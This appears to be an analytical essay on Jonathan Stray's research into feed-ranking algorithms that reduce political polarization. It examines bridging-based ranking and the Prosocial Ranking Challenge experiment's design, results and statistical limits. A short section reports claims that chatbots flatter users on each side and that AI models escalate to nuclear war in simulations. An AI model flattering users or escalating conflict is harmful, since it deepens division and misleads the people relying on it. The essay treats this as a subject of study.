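Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri offered another explanation for the Meta results. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they thought that comparing individual users misses changes in what publishers produce, and they added that conflict escalates over years. The effects can also reach people who never use the platform. In South Sudan, people passed on hate speech from Facebook to fighters they knew at the front who had no internet access. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers can't easily give one society a different feed and keep another for comparison. Piccardi and colleagues' result is better evidence for Stray's view because it doesn't rely on unmeasured effects.

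### Objections

Post X in the example could be a malicious rumour or a true account of police violence against a minority, and a rule that takes the lower approval figure would give both the same score. Clyde (2022) raised this kind of objection against Ovadya in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. He feared that a system optimized for bridging would soften debate and silence some views, and asked whether climate advocates should play down bad news. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves point out that posts expressing prejudice against a small group could score well if left and right share that prejudice. In a 2023 article for Nieman Lab, they also asked whether bridging might amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones.

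Hendrix similarly argued to Stray that worry about polarization may be misplaced when democracy is eroding and people of colour are at a disadvantage. Stray mostly agreed, but answered that a country needs a "just peace", a term from the study of how wars end. If the injustices behind a war remain, the war will start again. He added that anyone on the left who can't name a single legitimate grievance on the right has lost touch with people there, and that this makes both justice and peace harder to achieve. Peacebuilders had met the objection before. In the talk *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (2023), Stray quoted John Paul Lederach, a writer on conflict transformation, whose colleagues had suspected that "resolution" was another way to cover up needed changes.

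This is a better defence of the goal than of the ranking rule. Platforms can't tell from approval figures whether a group's anger is justified, and Stray and his co-authors don't want platforms to judge which side is right. The risk is smaller if bridging is only one term in the ranking score, because an angry post about a real injustice would then lose only some of its reach.

A bridging ranker may also favor bland posts. A kitten video that 80 per cent of each group likes would rank above post X and post Y. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that promoting puppy videos could raise approval across groups without improving political discussion. The 2023 paper proposes using surveys to judge a ranker by its effect on the conflict, rather than by the number of bridging posts it finds. Twitter's staff did something similar when they compared eight ways of scoring notes by asking people whether they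 agreed with the misleading post and whether they trusted the note. One ranker in Stray's experiment addressed the problem more directly by replacing political posts only with other political posts.

Surveys can mislead too. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced dislike of the other party but increased support for partisan violence. A platform that used only the feeling thermometer would have counted the intervention as a success.

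Hendrix also asked how Stray would answer someone who accused him of wanting an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray replied that freedom of expression and a working democracy both matter, and that a platform has to balance them. He said that no feed is neutral, and that trying to influence people is not illegitimate in itself, since education and public health do it too. Every feed does have some influence, but an accidental effect on political attitudes is different from a deliberate attempt to change them. A company that can make people warmer towards their opponents can also make them colder, as Piccardi and colleagues did on a small scale.

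Stray does not think a few executives and engineers should make these choices. In their 2023 paper, he and his co-authors propose that people outside the companies agree on public measures of conflict and hold platforms to them. They are also more cautious about maximizing such measures than Stray was in his earlier work. In 2021 he wrote that recommenders might need to include a measure of polarization in their objective, the quantity they maximize. The published version of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* kept this proposal but added that any metric used as a target may have harmful consequences. In 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that an imperfect metric can help as long as it does not carry much weight in the objective.

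### From feeds to chatbots

By the time of his November 2023 talk, in which he quoted Lederach, Stray had extended the argument to search engines, chatbots and software that summarizes text. He wanted them to avoid worsening conflict as a side effect, resist people who try to escalate it, and support peacebuilders. He planned to define good conflict, find ways to measure it, and feed the measurements back into AI systems. For the first step, he was assembling an international team to review how people describe good and bad conflict in six languages, including Arabic and Chinese.

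For the second, he tested whether language models could apply the Dignity Index, which scores political speech from 1 to 8 by how much contempt or dignity it shows. The five human raters had an average error of 0.52 points, compared with 0.64 for a language model trained for the task and 0.80 for Anthropic's Claude without special training. Stray's slide described the performance as similar to that of humans. This is fair for the trained model, but Claude did worse than four of the five raters.

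In 2020 Stray presented feeds as a narrower and easier problem than AGI. On his website, he now calls AI-driven conflict a "catastrophic AI risk" and warns that people will destroy each other if machines encourage their worst impulses. By his account, AI models leave people surer of their own views, give opposing sides different facts and, in simulations, escalate to nuclear war 95 per cent of the time. He relates this work to research on cooperative AI but considers it distinct because he sees conflict as more than the absence of cooperation.

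The first two of these claims continue his work on feeds, since a chatbot that flatters each side could divide people much as a ranking algorithm does. The nuclear figure concerns a different danger, which Stray's existing measures would not detect because a feeling thermometer records how voters regard each other, not what a machine would advise a general to do. The 95 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a real war, because how often a model escalates in a simulation depends on the scenario and the options that researchers give it.

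## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: design, results and limits

Stray had been urging platforms since 2021 to measure how their feeds affect political conflict. In January 2024, he and colleagues set out to do this from outside the platforms. They offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms and promised to test up to five of them on real users' feeds. They thought there were plenty of ideas for better feeds, but that people outside the platforms had trouble testing them.

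### The competition

Teams first submitted a prototype and an explanation of what it should change. Up to ten finalists would get $1,000 each and a month to build a version fast enough for live use, and those who managed it would share another $50,000. The judges, academics from fields such as political science, psychology and computer science, looked for a plausible theory, an effect large enough to detect and a change that seemed desirable. A ranker also had to be unobtrusive, because if it drove people out of the experiment, those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the control group.

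Twenty-one teams entered and eight became finalists, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog. The finalists that did not reach the experiment included Jana Lasser and an Australian team. Lasser wanted to discourage people from scrolling further once the good posts had run out. The Australian team had a language model play people with different political views, rank the feed once for each, and merge the rankings, as Nickels (2024) describes in *ADM+S researchers finalists in UC Berkeley Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

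The competition supplied three of the five rankers that Stray's team tested. The team chose the other two, partly because they were simple and only reordered posts. Both use Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that moderators and researchers already used to detect toxic comments. Jigsaw partly funded these two tests. Some of its staff, the judges and the winning teams are co-authors of the paper, so many of the people who reported the results had a stake in the rankers. To limit their freedom to pick flattering results, they preregistered the study, publicly recording their methods and the outcomes they would measure before switching the rankers on.

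### The five rankers

*Uprank Bridging* looks for six qualities in the wording of a post or comment: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It puts the items with the highest average at the top. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts two others:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six good qualities. P is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T is the average of toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

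Suppose a bus rider in the invented town posts a moving account of her night shifts that also calls motorists selfish pigs, and the classifiers give it 0.70 for B, 0.60 for P and 0.40 for T. A drier post about the bus budget gets 0.55, 0.10 and 0. The first ranker places the moving post first, 0.70 to 0.55, while the second places the drier post first, 0.50 to 0.20.

*Diverse Approval* considers whether people on both sides value a post, which is what Ovadya and Thorburn meant by bridging. The previous two rankers do not, despite their names. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political or social issues with others that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated as valuable and engaging for both the average Republican and the average Democrat. Each replacement had to score at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 for both parties. Among these, the ranker favoured posts whose lower score was highest,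 the same rule that put post Y ahead of post X. But the scores were the model's estimates of approval, and the team did not systematically check them.

*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed with posts that go against political stereotypes. One example in its instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California. The language model GPT-4o picked the posts from several hundred sources and excluded outrage and conspiracy theories.

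*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services considered reliable. These posts made up at most 15 per cent of what a person saw in a day. A quarter of them came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and the rest from the middle. Stray helped to build this ranker, which is the closest of the five to what he wanted from personalized news in 2012. But it matched stories to the topics already in a person's feed, and could not identify whom a story affected or who could act on it.

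### How the experiment ran

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, it fetched roughly the first 50 posts the platform had selected, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. Advertisements stayed where they were. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. The server responded in half a second for every participant, so a slower feed can't explain differences between the groups. The extension did not work on phones.

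Most of the money went to recruiting participants, which cost over $400,000. Survey companies screened more than 250,000 people to find regular desktop users. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Participants were to be paid $5 for each of two later surveys, and Stray and colleagues suspect that many left immediately because they were confused about when they would be paid.

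Everyone kept their normal feed for at least the first two weeks. The two Perspective rankers started on 6 September 2024 and the other three in early October, though these three did not start on Facebook until 21 October. The second survey took place in the week before the 5 November election and the third in mid-January 2025. The rankers ran until February, so the study lasted about six months, but people took the last survey after only three to four months of changed feeds. Some Facebook users took the second survey little more than a week after their feeds changed. The reported effect on polarization combines the second and third surveys.

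### Results

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one, about 40 points on average, narrowed by 1.5 points. People became slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

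Users' experience of the platforms got worse by 0.038 SD. The index of experience is based on whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. The table gives each ranker's results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the ranker had no effect.

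| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
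| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even with Add News, which was designed to improve it. The result on violence matters most for Stray's argument. The rankers' effect on dislike may have been too small to change support for violence, or the link between the two may be weaker than he thinks.

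Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", individually reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount, but this doesn't show that they work better than the others. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.077 SD to a fall of 0.011 SD for Add News, and from a fall of 0.046 SD to a rise of 0.024 SD for Diverse Approval. The two could have the same true effect, or Diverse Approval could even be better. The team had planned for about 1,500 people per ranker, expecting this to be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD four times out of five, but the largest effect it found was less than 0.05 SD. When effects are this hard to detect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

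The experiment therefore provides little evidence about bridging-based ranking as Ovadya defined it. Only one ranker followed his definition, and it had the smallest estimated effect. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names instead tested whether promoting considerate language helps.

### How secure is the drop in polarization?

The pooled estimate has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to −0.003 SD, which only just excludes zero. The interval for the better-known fall of 1.5 points includes zero, running from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. Neither half of the change, warmer feelings towards opponents or cooler feelings towards one's own side, is significant by itself.

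Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes and report no correction for multiple tests. Ten independent tests with no real effects would have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. Under the simplest correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by ten, the drop in polarization (with a p-value of about 0.02) would no longer be significant, but the worsening of user experience still would be. This correction is probably too harsh, because the outcomes are related and four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization. The 2.1-point drop that Piccardi and colleagues found on X also makes a real effect more believable. Still, the evidence that the rankers made the platforms less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarized.

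The loss of participants is less of a problem for the comparison between groups than it may appear. The people who removed the extension in the first week did so before any ranker had changed their feeds, so the rankers can't have caused them to leave. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but 53 per cent of the sample answered at least one of the two later surveys, and the rate was almost identical with and without a ranker. The team also found no sign that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups. The losses do make the polarization result less precise, because it is based on the roughly 5,000 people who answered a later survey, not on all 9,386.

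It is harder to say whom the result applies to. Participants were willing to install a stranger's software for a small payment and did at least 30 per cent of their social media browsing on a computer. About 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way. Polarization fell about as much among Democrats as among everyone else, so the political tilt probably didn't produce the drop. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimated drop was only 0.015 SD and not significant. That may be because the effect comes mostly from X or because the group was smaller.

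### Two and a half years of polarization

Stray and colleagues divide the 1.5 points by the 0.6 points that American polarization has been gaining each year, and conclude that the rankers reversed about two and a half years of the rise. This gives a fair sense of scale, but the interval for the thermometer gap corresponds to anything from five years to none. Even if the rankers' effect stayed the same, the gap would be back where it started in two and a half years if the national trend continued. The 1.5-point reduction is also less than 4 per cent of a 40-point gap.

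Other methods have larger effects at first. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which found that attempts to reduce polarization moved the thermometer by 5.4 points on average. Most of these were single sessions, such as a conversation or a quiz, and the review raised doubts about how long the effects last and how many people such methods can reach. A platform can change the feed for everybody and leave it that way. In the announcement of the results, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray went further and called the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment can't support this claim, because the last survey took place while the rankers were still running.

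### Engagement

Participants spent less time on two of the three platforms, although the paper's subtitle is "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". Daily use fell by 22 seconds (about 7 per cent) on Facebook and 12 seconds (about 11 per cent) on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds (about 11 per cent) on X. The percentages are this large because participants used these sites on their computers for only a few minutes a day.

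Across the three platforms combined, time spent fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2 per cent. The drop was not quite statistically significant, but became significant when the researchers included people who had kept the extension for only two days. The total number of likes, comments and other actions did not change significantly. "Without sacrificing engagement" is therefore a defensible but generous description of the combined figures. But the platforms belong to different companies, so a gain on X does not compensate Meta for lost time on Facebook.

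Stray and colleagues present these time figures as averages for all five rankers, but they match the figures for the two Perspective rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X would be a gain of 0.13 minutes, not 0.32. The statistical model may explain the discrepancy. It compares people on the same date who are equally far from the start of their treatment, and it gives the control group the earliest start date. The three rankers that started a month later may therefore have had no matching control participants. If so, the headline time figures describe only two rankers. The survey results come from a simpler model and do not have this problem.

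The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker best supports the subtitle. It reduced polarization without significantly changing user experience or total time, although it too reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day. Add News reduced polarization equally well but had the worst result for user experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued, but the second explanation doesn't fit Add News, which removed nothing. Stray also pointed out that a company would have tested the rankers on users and improved them beforehand, which his team had not done.

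Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, welcomed the results but noticed the same mismatch between the headline and the two platforms where users spent less time. He guessed that X had become so infuriating that the new feeds came as a relief. If so, Diverse Approval should also have increased time on X, since it replaced political posts with ones that both parties were supposed to like, but it reduced time there by half a minute a day. Stray says he doesn't know why X was different.

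Stafford was also struck that all five rankers pointed towards less polarization, and concluded that most alternatives would improve on the platforms' own ranking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all five were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would look better.

The result on X does support a narrower claim by Stray and colleagues, that not every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its business and the good of society. At least one ranker seems to have made X's users less polarized and led them to spend more time there.

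### On a real platform

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company adopted such a ranker. The ranker would reach people's phones, where they do most of their browsing. People who are less polarized share less polarizing material, so their friends' feeds would change too. Journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to whatever the new ranking rewarded.

The argument about creators is the most important. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) makes the same argument, which fits how publishers and parties reacted to Facebook's 2018 change. But creators also adapt to what a ranker measures. If it rewards compassionate wording, a politician could learn to attack opponents in a compassionate tone, and the ranking would become less valuable.

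Other differences could make the effect smaller. The researchers offered participants $10 and a chance to win $500 for keeping the extension, whereas ordinary users who disliked a new feed could leave. People who were not Democrats spent 0.69 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, while Democrats' time hardly changed. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak, but if the difference is real, a company that made its feed more civil might lose conservative users. Nobody has tested any of this directly. The experiment changed feeds for a few thousand scattered people, which is too few to alter what anyone writes.

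Several members of the team have started building GreenEarth, a project that is closer to a real test. It aims to create open-source recommender software for the AT Protocol, the public system that Bluesky and several other apps run on. Users would be able to choose prosocial feeds or make their own. In March 2026, Stray said the work was under way but gave no launch date.

Bluesky suits this purpose because outsiders can supply feeds without the company's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers can replace Bluesky's built-in feeds, and the app itself, while people stay on the same network. GreenEarth could therefore reach people on their phones, which the browser extension could not. But people who pick a prosocial feed are likely to differ from those who don't, so a fair test would still have to assign feeds at random. It would also need enough users for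 writers to notice which kinds of posts the feed ranks highly.
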